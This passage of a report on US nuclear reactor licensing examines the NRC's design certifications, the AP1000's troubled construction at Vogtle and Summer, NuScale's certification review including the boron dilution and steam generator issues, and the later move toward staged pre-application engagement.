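| System 80+ | Combustion Engineering | Pressurized water, 1,350 MW | March 1989 | May 1997 | No |
| AP600 | Westinghouse | Passive pressurized water, 600 MW | June 1992 | December 1999 | No |
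| AP1000 | Westinghouse | Passive pressurized water, 1,100 MW | March 2002 | January 2006 | Yes; Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia |
| ESBWR | GE Hitachi | Passive boiling water, 1,500 MW | August 2005 | October 2014 | No |
| APR1400 | Korea Electric Power and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power | Pressurized water, 1,400 MW | December 2014 | May 2019 | No; built in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates |
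| NuScale | NuScale Power | Twelve small pressurized water modules, 50 MW each | December 2016 | January 2023 | No |

The list leaves out designs whose sponsors gave up during the review. In 1996 General Electric abandoned its application for the SBWR, a smaller predecessor of the ESBWR, and in 2015 the French company Areva suspended its application for the U.S. EPR. Of the seven designs that finished the review, only the AP1000 has been built in the United States.

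## The AP1000: what happened when a certified design was built, 2006 to 2026

The AP1000 is the only full American test of whether early approval prevents expensive surprises during construction. One group of utilities used the certified design for Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, and another used it for V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3 in South Carolina. Vogtle's owners finished about seven years late, at more than twice the original price, and Summer's owners abandoned construction partway through.

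### The design kept changing after certification

The NRC certified the AP1000 in January 2006, using Revision 15 of Westinghouse's design control document. Westinghouse applied to amend the certification in May 2007, before any utility had a license to build the plant. One reason was that the 2006 version assumed a site on hard rock, and Vogtle stands on deep soil. Westinghouse also wanted to complete some engineering that the first certification had left open, and the NRC was preparing a rule that would make designers assess what would happen if a large aircraft hit the plant.

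Much of the review concerned the shield building, the thick outer structure around the steel containment. Westinghouse had replaced much of the building's ordinary reinforced concrete with modules made of concrete between steel plates. In October 2009 the NRC told the company that it had not shown that the new structure could withstand the required loads. Westinghouse changed the design and tested samples. An NRC structural engineer, John Ma, still objected because some samples had failed in a brittle way, cracking suddenly instead of bending first. His managers and the ACRS concluded that the building had enough margin in the places where Westinghouse planned to use the type of module that had failed this way. The NRC approved the amendment in December 2011, as Revision 19.

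The reviewers had found a structural problem while it could still be fixed on paper, as Part 52 was meant to allow. But Georgia Power, Vogtle's largest owner and one of the design's first customers, had signed the construction contract in April 2008, and work at the site began while the NRC was still reviewing the shield building. The commissioners approved Vogtle's combined licenses in February 2012 by four votes to one. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented because the licenses did not bind the owners to make the safety changes expected after the Fukushima accident of March 2011.

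### Seven years late

Georgia Power reported its schedule regularly to the state's utility regulator. The main revisions show when the project lost time.

| Schedule set in | Unit 3 in service | Unit 4 in service | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | April 2016 | April 2017 | The state approved the project. |
| 2012 | November 2016 | November 2017 | The NRC issued the licenses later than the owners had planned. |
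| 2013 | Late 2017 | Late 2018 | The builders had trouble with the Unit 3 foundation, and prefabricated modules arrived late. |
| 2015 | Mid-2019 | Mid-2020 | Module and construction delays continued. |
| 2017 | November 2021 | November 2022 | Westinghouse went bankrupt and the owners reorganized the project. |
| Actual | July 2023 | April 2024 | The pandemic, failed tests and electrical repairs caused further delays. |

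The owners had expected to spend about $14 billion, including financing. The final cost was close to $35 billion, counting $3.7 billion that Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, paid to end its obligations to the project.

At Summer, the owners stopped work on July 31, 2017, after spending about $9 billion. In a staff paper on licensing large reactors, the NRC (2026) expects anyone who wants to finish those units to apply for a new combined license. The applicant could reuse much of the old application, but would have to establish what the earlier builders had completed and whether the equipment was still in good condition. It might also have to repeat some ITAAC that the plant had already passed.

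### Why a certified plant needed nearly 200 amendments

The NRC approved nearly 200 license amendments during Vogtle's construction and startup, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066*. Some dealt with parts of the license other than the certified design, such as operating limits or the wording of the ITAAC.

Many did change the design, because certification had not required finished construction drawings. A construction crew needs to know where every reinforcing bar goes, how a pipe gets past a cable tray, and how much a wall may deviate from its planned position. Westinghouse and its partners were still working out these details after construction began, and they changed the design when parts did not fit or a crew could not build something as drawn.

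Southern Nuclear, which held the licenses for the owners, could on its own make most changes to the supporting detail in Tier 2, but it needed the NRC's approval to change anything in Tier 1 or Tier 2*. Those two categories contained exact dimensions and engineering methods, so a small problem on site could lead to a federal licensing case.

The gap beside one wall at Unit 3 is a good example. The reactor's containment and auxiliary building share a foundation called the nuclear island. In an earthquake, the island and the neighboring buildings would sway separately, so the certified design required them to be at least 4 inches apart above ground level. That minimum was an ITAAC acceptance criterion and therefore part of Tier 1. Along Wall 11 of the auxiliary building, the finished gap was slightly too narrow.

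Southern Nuclear could have cut back the concrete, but it instead calculated how far the buildings would move in the design earthquake and concluded that they would still not touch. In February 2020 it asked the NRC to amend its license and, because the required gap was in Tier 1, to grant an exemption from the certification rule. The NRC published a notice inviting requests for a hearing. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, an environmental group, requested one in May, arguing that the nuclear island was sinking unevenly under its own weight. A licensing board rejected the request in August because it was not adequately supported, and the NRC approved the smaller gap.

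The gap mattered for safety because colliding buildings could damage equipment needed to shut down the reactor. But the original 4 inches included a margin, and the engineering question was only whether the remaining gap was big enough. If the criterion had required a gap larger than the calculated movement plus a stated margin, Southern Nuclear might have been able to show compliance without changing its license. The designer had chosen a number that was easy to measure, which is usually good in an ITAAC, but it was stricter than the safety case required.

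This amendment probably did not delay the plant, because Unit 3 did not load fuel until October 2022. The NRC also had a procedure that let Southern Nuclear continue construction using a proposed change, at its own risk, while the staff reviewed the request. The number of amendments is therefore a poor measure of how much licensing delayed the plant, though each one took engineers and lawyers away from other work.

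### What caused the delays

**Licensing** accounts for some of the lost time. The 2012 schedule moved each unit back by seven months after the licenses arrived late. Then NRC inspectors found that reinforcing steel for the Unit 3 foundation did not match the approved design, and Southern Nuclear needed an amendment before its builders could pour the concrete in March 2013. Attributing the whole slip up to the 2013 schedule to licensing gives about 20 of Unit 3's 88 months of delay. That is probably too high, since late modules contributed to the second part of the slip, but it excludes any later waits for approval.

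The contractors' claims suggest a smaller share of the cost. In 2012 they sought roughly $900 million from the owners for late NRC approvals and associated design changes, including changes to the shield building. The owners disputed the claim. The full amount would be less than 5% of the project's eventual overrun of about $20 billion, but the claim covered only the early years.

**Incomplete design** probably mattered more. The engineering company Bechtel assessed the Summer project for its owners and reported in early 2016 that crews often could not build from the drawings they received. Each revision could delay other work, and some also needed an amendment. Some of the apparent licensing delay therefore came from starting construction with unfinished drawings. But the certification rules made those late changes more expensive, so the two causes are hard to separate completely.

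The **supply chain** was also unprepared. American companies had built almost no reactors for a generation, and the AP1000 depended on large modules made in factories and assembled on site. A factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, delivered many of the early modules late, with defects or incomplete quality records. Designers had expected the modules to save time, but crews had to wait for them before installing the surrounding structures.

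China's first four AP1000s help separate these causes from American licensing. Construction began at Sanmen in April 2009, and the builders planned to have the first unit running in 2013. It entered commercial service in September 2018, after late design changes and repeated problems with the reactor coolant pumps. These projects had a different regulator and an experienced construction industry but were still about five years late. A new design with immature suppliers seems enough to cause a long delay. World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026) counted four AP1000s operating in China by July 2026 and another 12 under construction.

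**Contractor failure** made matters worse in the United States. Responsibility for construction at Vogtle passed from Shaw to CB&I, which bought Shaw, and then to Westinghouse, with Fluor managing the work. Westinghouse had accepted much of the risk of higher costs and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear then took over the project and brought in Bechtel to run construction. The schedule issued that year moved Unit 3 back by 29 months, the largest single slip. That slip included delays from before the bankruptcy, which the new managers had to admit because the earlier schedules had been unrealistic.

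The last delays had more to do with workmanship. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that builders had installed safety-related electrical cables at Unit 3 without the required separation, and that Southern Nuclear had not promptly identified and corrected the problems. A fire or other fault can disable two backup systems if their cables run too close together. The repairs took months, but calling this a regulatory delay would be misleading, since the plant did not match its approved design.

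The evidence suggests that NRC licensing was a secondary cause of Vogtle's delay, and that the main causes were an unfinished design, weak suppliers and poor construction management. Certification did settle the basic safety case, so nobody had to redesign the passive cooling system halfway through construction, as could have happened under the old two-step process. But the NRC had never checked whether the design was easy to build, and certification could not make up for inexperienced suppliers.

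### From 15 years to 40

When the NRC wrote Part 52 in 1989, it chose a 15-year term for certifications so that plants could gain operating experience before renewal. The AP1000's first term would have ended in 2021, two years before the first American unit entered service. The NRC (2021) updated the design that year and extended the certification by five years.

The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) applied the new 40-year term to future designs and to the five certifications still in force. It did not cover System 80+ or the AP600, whose certifications had already expired without a renewal application. The change moved the AP1000's expiry date to February 2046.

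The NRC estimated that the change would save the agency and industry about $56.7 million over 65 years, mostly by avoiding renewals from which reviewers would learn little. The saving is sensible but very small compared with the cost of one reactor.

Two of the four comments opposed the longer term. An anonymous commenter argued that renewals give the NRC regular opportunities to update old designs, while the finality rules restrict what it can change between renewals. The NRC replied that it could already amend a certification at any time, for any reason that would allow it to require changes at renewal. It cited the AP1000's 2011 amendment, which addressed aircraft impacts, as an example of a successful update. This answers the legal point, but renewal also forces someone to look at the whole design by a set date, which the power to amend does not do.

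### Folding in Vogtle's lessons

By 2026 the certified AP1000 design no longer matched the plants Southern Nuclear was operating. A company that wanted to copy Vogtle would have had to start with the older design and seek approval again for changes the NRC had already examined. In April Westinghouse applied to put the changes into Revision 20 of the design control document and to renew the certification for 40 years. Westinghouse (2026) chose Vogtle Unit 4 as the reference plant.

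Westinghouse first needed an exemption from the NRC's timetable. Under the 2025 rule, it could not apply for renewal until 2043, 36 months before expiry. The NRC granted the exemption on June 24, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves Westinghouse exemption request for AP1000 DC* (2026).

The NRC (2026) described the application as the first to revise a certified American design using construction and operating experience. It planned to finish the technical review in about four months, by August 31. The review could be short because the staff did not plan to repeat their earlier work. They would check that Revision 20 correctly included the safety-significant changes they had approved for Vogtle, but would not examine changes that Southern Nuclear had been allowed to make on its own.

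This is efficient, and each of those changes should have passed the test for minor effects on safety. But many small changes can interact, and a narrow review might not reveal their combined effect. The operating record of the two Vogtle units offers some reassurance, but ordinary operation does not test how a plant behaves in a severe earthquake or after a large pipe break.

### Why one comment stopped the renewal

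The NRC issued the renewal as a direct final rule, a shortcut in which it publishes a final rule and a matching proposal together. The final rule takes effect on a date announced in advance unless someone makes a significant objection by the deadline. If someone does, the agency withdraws the rule and treats the comments as responses to the proposal. The NRC had also used direct final rules for the AP1000 update in 2021 and the 40-year term in 2025.

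The shortcut is meant for rules that the NRC expects to be uncontroversial. One person's comment can show that a rule is not, so the NRC considers what a comment says rather than how many people agree with it. In its 2025 notice, the NRC defined a significant adverse comment as one that explains why a rule would be inappropriate, ineffective or unacceptable without a change. For example, the comment might raise a relevant issue that the staff had not considered, or make them do more analysis.

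The NRC itself decides whether a comment meets this test. In 2025 it decided that neither opposing comment did, although it responded to both in detail. One objection was to the use of the direct final procedure. The NRC said the procedure avoided an unnecessary second round of review while still letting the public comment.

The NRC's announcement of October 14, 2026 made the AP1000 renewal sound final, but a significant comment could still stop the rule, and the agency withdrew it on December 4. EconoTimes did not identify the commenter or the objection. A withdrawal does not mean that the NRC agrees with the objection or has found the reactor unsafe.

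The existing certification remains in force until February 2046, and the withdrawal does not affect Vogtle's licenses. Revision 20 and the renewal to 2066 are on hold, but the NRC could still issue both in an ordinary final rule after answering the comment. The NRC staff said in their March paper that they would not need another comment period unless they changed the proposal significantly.

The immediate burden falls on companies that want to build the updated plant soon. Fermi America, for example, is seeking a combined license for four AP1000s in Texas, according to the NRC. An applicant can use the existing certification and request the Vogtle changes separately. This should be much easier than a first review because the staff have already evaluated those changes, but Revision 20 was supposed to remove this duplication.

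### Loosening the tiers

In 2017, before Vogtle was finished, the staff told the commissioners in a paper that they planned to use Tier 2* less and keep unnecessary detail out of Tier 1 in future certifications. The July 2026 proposal, part of what the NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, would go further by giving owners more freedom to change a certified design. Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to the trade magazine POWER. He expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

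The experience at Vogtle is a good reason for the NRC to require fewer formal approvals. The NRC could protect the purpose of a requirement, such as keeping two buildings from colliding, without making every dimension part of a federal regulation. Engineers could then resolve small construction problems faster, and reviewers would have more time for changes that could affect an accident.

The case for relying more on the owner's judgment is weaker. An owner evaluates changes when a project is already late and every extra month costs money, and Southern Nuclear's trouble with the electrical cables shows that even an experienced company can miss serious defects. If the NRC approves fewer changes in advance, it will depend more on inspectors to check the owner's evaluations.

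More freedom could also undo some of the benefit of copying Vogtle. Revision 20 was possible because one company had built two nearly identical units and recorded how they differed from the certified design. If the next five owners each make their own changes, Westinghouse will again have several versions of the AP1000, and the NRC will have to decide which one is standard.

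## NuScale: eight years of contact before an application, 2008 to 2025

NuScale Power, a small company from Oregon, talked with the NRC for more than eight years before it applied for certification. It still ran into trouble during the review, unlike the AP1000, whose worst troubles came after certification. The NRC certified NuScale's reactor but left three safety questions for a later applicant to answer. By then NuScale had moved on to a larger version. The case led both the industry and the NRC to ask why so much early contact had not settled more.

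### A reactor without pumps or diesel generators

NuScale's reactor grew out of work at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. Each module is a small pressurized water reactor with its core and two steam generators inside one vessel. The core heats water, which rises through a central pipe called the riser. The water then passes over the steam generators, cools, and sinks through an outer ring called the downcomer. This circulation needs no pumps. A close-fitting steel containment surrounds the vessel, and up to 12 modules stand in one pool below ground level. Each module produces 50 megawatts of electricity.

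In an accident, five valves can open to cool the core. Three release steam into the containment, where it condenses on the cold steel, and two let the water flow back into the vessel. One valve of each kind is enough, and the valves open without electricity. The plant therefore needs no emergency diesel generators, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), the rule that certified the design.

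The NRC had written its rules for large plants with pumps, diesel generators and no more than two reactors per control room. NuScale wanted six licensed operators to run all 12 modules from one room. NuScale therefore had good reason to ask early which rules would apply.

### What the early talks covered

NuScale asked the NRC for meetings in a letter dated January 23, 2008, according to the agency's *Pre-Application Review of the NuScale Design*. In two letters in 2010, the company listed the technical subjects it wanted to discuss and the reports it planned to submit. The talks paused briefly in 2011, when NuScale lost its main investor, then resumed and continued until the third quarter of 2016.

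In July 2012 NuScale sent the NRC staff a gap analysis identifying where its reactor would not meet existing rules in the usual way. In September 2015 NuScale proposed how many operators the plant would have. Meanwhile the staff wrote a review manual for this design to cover what their standard manual did not. They finished it in August 2016, four months before the application, according to the NRC's *Pre-Application Information for the NuScale US600 Design*.

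NuScale also relied heavily on topical reports, each of which lets the staff settle one technical question so that later applications can cite the result. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NuScale Makes History with Filing for SMR Design Approval* counted 15 that supported the application. In one, NuScale argued that the plant's safety systems did not depend on electrical power. Another described the computer model of a loss-of-coolant accident, and others covered the fuel's heat limits and the stability of the water flow.

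The staff approved many of these reports too late to guide the application. They accepted the electrical report in December 2017, a year after NuScale filed. According to an NRC list of safety evaluations, they approved the method for calculating heat limits in August 2018 and the loss-of-coolant model in February 2020. The reviewers therefore judged the plant at the same time as the methods behind its safety analysis.

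In *Industry Issues Guidelines for Advanced Reactor Regulatory Interactions*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called the early contact less effective than desired, because it had taken more than eight years and cost $12 million in NRC fees for a reactor based on proven technology.

Part of the explanation may be turnover among reviewers. Shortly before the filing, NRC staff visited NuScale's office to check a draft of the application. Atomic Insights' *NuScale Getting Ready For Design Certification Submission*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, reported that some of the staff seemed new to the project and knew little about the design. NuScale expected a bill of perhaps $500,000 for the exercise. This is one sympathetic writer's account of the company's impressions, but the NRC later said it should improve the continuity of its reviewers.

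The more important reason was that the design kept changing, and early agreement on a design is of little use if the developer later changes it. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) credits the early talks with familiarizing the staff with the reactor and resolving some key subjects. But it also describes a safety-critical valve that was not part of the design NuScale presented at the first meetings.

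### An application with tests still to come

NuScale filed its application on December 31, 2016, and the NRC docketed it in March 2017. The staff planned a 42-month review and finished it on time. They published their final safety evaluation on August 28, 2020, and gave the reactor a standard design approval in September.

*Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC* (Bergman 2021), a letter from the company's head of regulatory affairs, puts the cost of preparing the application and getting it reviewed at more than half a billion dollars. NRC reviewers spent over 250,000 hours on the review. NuScale made about two million pages of documents available to them, and the ACRS held some 40 meetings. The $12 million in pre-application fees was about 2% of the total cost. The early talks would have paid for themselves if they had prevented even one or two late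 redesigns.

When NuScale filed, it had not finished designing the piping or testing some of its most novel equipment. The most troublesome example was the inadvertent actuation block valve, the one missing from the early presentations. It keeps the emergency cooling valves shut while the reactor is at high pressure, because opening them too soon could damage the fuel. NuScale tested it during the review, and the results led to several changes and further analysis. Other tests led the company to raise the water level in the pool and strengthen the containment.

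The staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues, some of which came from missing information or an incomplete design. Written requests for information also took time. The staff had proposed that NuScale answer each one within 30 days, but the company asked for 60 and met that deadline for about 70% of the requests on the application. The NRC conceded that its staff had sometimes sent formal questions when examining NuScale's calculations first would have been quicker.

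Several disputes were about what a rule meant. In one, the staff wanted the accident analysis to treat the block valve as the single component that fails, but NuScale considered that failure too unlikely to count. The company took the question to the commissioners in December 2018, and they sided with NuScale in July 2019.

NuScale and the staff also disagreed about the shutdown rule. If the most powerful control rod stuck outside the core late in a fuel cycle, the reactor could restart at low power after a shutdown. NuScale defended its reading of the rule in a white paper in November 2016, but the staff did not tell the commissioners until October 2018 how they planned to resolve the matter. The staff required an exemption and then granted it, because the passive cooling system could easily remove the heat. It was one of 17 exemptions in the certification. A majority of the ACRS accepted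 it, and all the members agreed that it should not become a precedent.

Early contact had revealed the disagreement about the control rods, but nobody had to settle it before NuScale applied. Bergman wanted a formal appeal process for such cases, with a neutral person deciding within about 60 days. He wrote that without one, applicants give in to staff positions they think are wrong, because arguing takes time and money. The staff replied that applicants could already complain to senior managers or the commissioners, and that formal appeals would use more resources than they saved.

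### Three questions left open

The certification excludes three matters from finality, so an applicant who wants to build the plant must settle them:

- **The shielding wall.** Large steam, water and ventilation pipes pass through a wall between the modules and a neighboring gallery. NuScale calculated radiation doses as if the wall were solid, so the staff could not confirm the doses to workers.
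- **Leakage from gas monitoring.** After a severe accident, operators would draw gas out of the containment to check for hydrogen. The staff could not tell how much radioactive material might leak from this equipment, or whether a worker could safely reach the valve that shuts it off.
- **The steam generator tubes.** Water boils inside the tubes, and its flow can start to pulse or even reverse, an effect called density wave oscillation. NuScale had not shown that the tubes would stay intact and leak-tight under these conditions, or that its method of predicting them was sound.

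The steam generator problem was the most serious. NuScale had fitted a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube, and in an early revision of the application it stated that the restrictors would prevent the oscillations. In a later revision it said only that they would reduce the oscillations to acceptable limits, and by June 2020 it said they would reduce the potential for oscillations. NuScale had tested the restrictors only in steady forward flow. A broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once and interfere with core cooling, but NuScale's accident analysis did not include such an event. The staff noticed these gaps after issuing a version of their evaluation that was supposed to have no open items.

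The NRC argued that all three matters were narrow enough for a later applicant to resolve without affecting the rest of the design. Bergman argued that the first two should not have been excluded at all. He wrote that the staff had accepted general principles for shielding in earlier certifications, and that the accident behind the gas-monitoring question had a calculated probability below one in three billion a year. The company had accepted the exclusions because disputing them further would have delayed everything else.

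The ACRS supported certification with all three exclusions, though some members thought NuScale should have finished the steam generator work first. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the committee added that some uncertainty would remain until someone had built, tested and operated a module.

Excluding the steam generator question was more honest than pretending to have answered it, and it let the NRC approve the large part of the design that its reviewers understood. But the steam generators were central to a reactor sold on its simple cooling system, and the first utility to order the plant would have taken on the kind of late design risk that certification was supposed to remove.

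### Water without boron

A more alarming problem surfaced in early 2020, twelve years after NuScale first approached the NRC. Operators dissolve boron in the reactor's water to absorb neutrons and help limit the chain reaction. When water boils in the core during an accident, most of the boron stays behind, while the steam condenses elsewhere as almost pure water and collects in the downcomer. If something then pushed that water into the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart violently enough to damage the fuel.

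The ACRS raised the issue while examining topics that spanned many chapters of the application. NuScale responded by adding holes to the riser, so that water containing boron could mix with the water outside it, and by changing the conditions that trigger emergency cooling. The committee accepted that these changes worked until the emergency valves opened. After that, the water level would fall below the holes, and the downcomer could lose most of its boron within hours. The remaining danger came from the recovery, when operators would add water to return the plant to normal.

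Shanlai Lu, an NRC reviewer, refused to agree with the staff's conclusions. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) reported a preliminary calculation in which cold water sprayed into the top of the vessel drew diluted water through the whole core in under 60 seconds. Lu estimated that the resulting frequency of core damage was between one in three million and one in 30,000 a year. NuScale's own estimate for accidents starting inside the plant was about one in three billion a year for each module.

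Lu made a rough estimate by assuming that emergency cooling would operate at least once in 1,000 years, that a third of each fuel cycle was vulnerable, and that operators would make the necessary mistake between one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. Multiplying these numbers gives at most one event in about 300,000 years, so the top of Lu's range requires emergency cooling to operate ten times as often. Even the top of the range would meet the NRC's goal of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation, but it would be 100,000 times NuScale's figure. A very low calculated risk therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts thought of every important accident sequence.

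In the NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, Lu's supervisor agreed that NuScale had identified the mechanism late but disagreed that this made the analysis unacceptable. Restarting the injection systems would take several deliberate steps, so doing it at a dangerous moment would be the kind of operator error that the standard accident analysis does not have to cover. The NRC's research office had studied such errors separately and found that one kind of injection might cause a surge in power, but only under a very unlikely combination of conditions.

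The ACRS took a middle position. It recommended certification but did not completely accept the staff's view that the PRA could stay as it was. It wanted the first applicant for a combined license to work out a safe recovery and add the boron sequences to the PRA. March-Leuba (2020), a member of the committee, went a little further in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*. He described three recovery scenarios that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analyzed, and wanted the NRC to issue no combined license until someone had. He thought the analysis could reasonably wait until the rest of the plant was designed.

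The NRC did not add boron to its list of unresolved issues. In its certification rule, it concluded that an operator error during recovery was unlikely to damage the core and did not contribute significantly to risk. The staff had done enough work to make that judgment defensible, but the operating procedures it concerned did not yet exist.

Lu traced the mistake to the exercise in which NuScale's experts ranked the physical effects that their safety analysis had to cover. The company built its later models and tests around that ranking. It did not help that separate NRC branches reviewed separate chapters and often could not see how their piece affected the whole plant. The staff later recommended that a small team from several disciplines follow a new design from the pre-application stage onward.

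The episode also weakens NuScale's complaint that the ACRS review was unnecessarily broad. A committee that kept to the questions NuScale and the staff had already identified might have missed the boron problem. Bergman, who made the complaint, acknowledged that the review had produced useful insights.

### The certification and its critics

The NRC took another 29 months to turn its safety evaluation into a regulation. It published a proposed rule in July 2021 and allowed 105 days for comments. Of the nine comments it received, six supported certification, one opposed it and two took no position.

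Meanwhile, a staff member filed a formal dissent about the strength of the reactor building in an earthquake, objecting to NuScale's practice of averaging forces across parts of the structure. A review panel judged the design acceptable, and the staff member appealed. In February 2022 the agency's top staff official ordered the reviewers to document their reasoning on the averaging method more fully. They did so in May without changing their conclusion. The final rule appeared on January 19, 2023.

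Other critics thought the NRC had demanded too much. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* pointed to a 12,000-page application for a smaller, simpler version of a reactor type the agency had regulated for decades. The institute argued that if certifying a familiar type of reactor was so hard, developers of unfamiliar ones would do worse. NuScale similarly argued that the staff had spent much of their time on events so improbable that they hardly mattered.

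The staff partly agreed. They wrote that they should have used risk information earlier to decide where to look closely, and that they had never given NuScale an estimate of how many hours the review would take. But they attributed much of the extra work to the company's late tests and design changes. They asked future applicants to declare everything still unfinished when they file.

Both criticisms have some force. The staff probably spent too long on minor points, and they also nearly missed a major one. A lighter review would have been cheaper, but the boron and steam generator problems suggest that a new arrangement of parts can behave in unfamiliar ways even when the coolant is familiar.

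### A larger module and a lost customer

NuScale had raised the module's planned output to 77 megawatts in 2020, mainly to make its electricity cheaper, since a module with 50% more output costs less than 50% more to build. The certification covered only the 50-megawatt version. The National Academies warn that early approval tends to freeze a design, and in this case the company had changed its plans before the approval became final. NuScale submitted the larger design 18 days before the NRC published the rule certifying the smaller one.

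This time NuScale asked only for a standard design approval. NRC staff checked a draft and told the company in November 2022 that it had significant gaps, including in its treatment of loss-of-coolant accidents and the steam generator oscillations (NRC, 2022). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the draft was "not ready for prime time" and that he expected a long delay. NuScale answered that such comments from the NRC were a normal part of preparing an application. It filed about six weeks later, but the NRC did not docket the application until July 31, 2023.

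While the NRC staff were reviewing the design, NuScale lost its first American customer. Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of community-owned utilities, had planned to build six of the larger modules at the Idaho National Laboratory. In January 2023 the expected construction cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with federal subsidies. Steel and other materials had become more expensive, and interest rates had risen. The member utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output, and in November 2023 the group and NuScale cancelled the project.

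Licensing was at most an indirect cause. The long review may have pushed construction into a period of higher prices, but the half billion dollars spent on the first approval did not make the plant's steel more expensive. Safety approval also gave the utilities no assurance that they could afford the electricity.

The second review went faster than the first. The staff approved the larger design in May 2025.

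| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each module | 50 MW | 77 MW |
| Application | December 31, 2016 | January 1, 2023 |
| Docketed | March 2017 | July 31, 2023 |
| Staff finished | August 2020 | May 2025 |
| Time from application | 44 months | 29 months |
| Time from docketing | 41 months | 22 months |

Much of the saving came from reusing earlier work. The staff and the ACRS did what the committee called a "delta review", focusing on the differences between the two designs. NuScale also extended several approved methods instead of replacing them. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists supplements that widened the range of the earlier heat-limit method and applied the existing fuel analysis to the larger module. The methods had outlasted the design NuScale developed them for, so the topical reports may have been more valuable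 than the certification.

The steam generators still needed new evidence. NuScale measured the oscillations in tests in 2022, but when it submitted its method for predicting them, NRC reviewers found that the data files were missing. Without those files, the reviewers could not compare the predictions with the measurements, and they treated the submission as incomplete.

In August 2025 NuScale sent the NRC a new engagement plan for companies that want to build the approved plant. It had also submitted topical reports, which the NRC listed as under review, on how such a plant would classify emergencies and organize its response to them.

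## Early contact becomes a staged review, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) issued a guideline on how reactor developers should plan their contact with the NRC before applying. It used NuScale's talks as an example of contact that had cost too much and achieved too little. Dozens of organizations were then designing reactors. Many of these designs were cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt and differed from existing plants far more than NuScale's did. Over the next four years the industry, Congress and the NRC staff turned early contact into a voluntary program with standard documents and a list of topics. Developers who completed the program were offered a shorter review.

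### The engagement plan

NEI's *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018), a working draft, suggests that a developer's plan might cover who owns the company, how the reactor works, how much of the technology is proven, which kind of license the company wants, and which questions it needs to settle early. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Engagement Plan* page, the plan also lists the meetings the developer wants, the documents it will submit, and the proposed dates.

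The staff want these plans mainly so that they can assign reviewers. Michael Dudek, who ran one of the NRC's licensing branches for new reactors, explained at a conference session in March 2022 that when a developer sends in work without warning, the agency may have no budget or specialist available to review it. The session is transcribed in the NRC's *Preapplication Engagement for New and Advanced Reactors* (2022).

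The plan is not part of a license application, and the NRC cannot require one. NEI presented its topics as suggestions and set no minimum. It also described a "zipper plan", in which each manager at the company is paired with someone of similar rank at the NRC, so both sides know where to take disagreements their engineers cannot settle. This gives a developer some help, but much less than the neutral decision within 60 days that NuScale later asked for.

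Two of the draft's warnings show how little the NRC controls at this stage. Companies usually start designing and testing before the agency has approved their quality assurance program, the procedures for controlling designs, purchases, tests and records. If reviewers later find the program inadequate, the company may have to repeat the work. The other warning is that the legal duty to report serious defects does not begin until the NRC dockets an application. NEI suggested that developers might adopt similar reporting earlier, but before docketing, what the NRC learns depends on what a developer chooses to share.

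The NRC has posted several plans as examples, including ones for Westinghouse's AP300 and Radiant's Kaleidos microreactor. Holtec's *Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2023) for a small reactor covers the period before a construction permit application under the two-step Part 50 route. Developers who still had engineering to finish were returning to that route.

### Congress asks for stages

The *Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act* became law in January 2019. Section 103 required the NRC to develop strategies for licensing advanced reactors in stages, using topical reports, standard design approvals and other tools. The agency also had to look for ways to make reviews faster, cheaper and more predictable.

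Congress defined two early steps in the Act. A "licensing project plan" resembles an engagement plan but must give schedules and deliverables in enough detail for the developer and the NRC to plan staffing years ahead. A "conceptual design assessment" is an early NRC review of preliminary design information against the agency's rules. The developer and the NRC agree beforehand on its topics, cost and schedule.

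The idea for such an assessment came from Canada, whose nuclear regulator already offered one. According to NEI, the NRC staff first discussed writing guidance for an American version, then concluded that existing rules already let them do something similar case by case. They had done it for PRISM and the MHTGR. Now they were also willing to review parts of a design this way, whereas the older policy had favored reviewing the whole plant.

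So American developers could choose among several instruments but had no fixed early assessment. A company can concentrate its money, and the reviewers' time, on the questions most likely to stop it getting a license. But nobody at the NRC has to examine the whole plant early, so reviews of separate reports could miss a problem like NuScale's boron dilution, just as reviews of separate chapters did. By 2022 the NRC's division for advanced reactors had begun to use core teams, small groups that follow one design throughout, which should reduce this risk.

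### The 2021 white paper and the guidance that replaced it

The NRC staff's draft white paper *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactor Application Reviews* (May 2021) lists the subjects they wanted to see early and the kind of document suited to each. The staff offered a shorter application review in return for this early engagement. They called the process equivalent to "a staged licensing approach" because they would review key elements of a design and record their conclusions before the application arrived.

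The comparison with licensing is only partly right, because nothing in the white paper requires a developer to get approval before continuing. Under Part 50, a company may not start building without a construction permit. Under the white paper, a developer can ignore the staff's feedback, skip a topic or keep designing during a review, and the only consequence is a greater risk of problems later.

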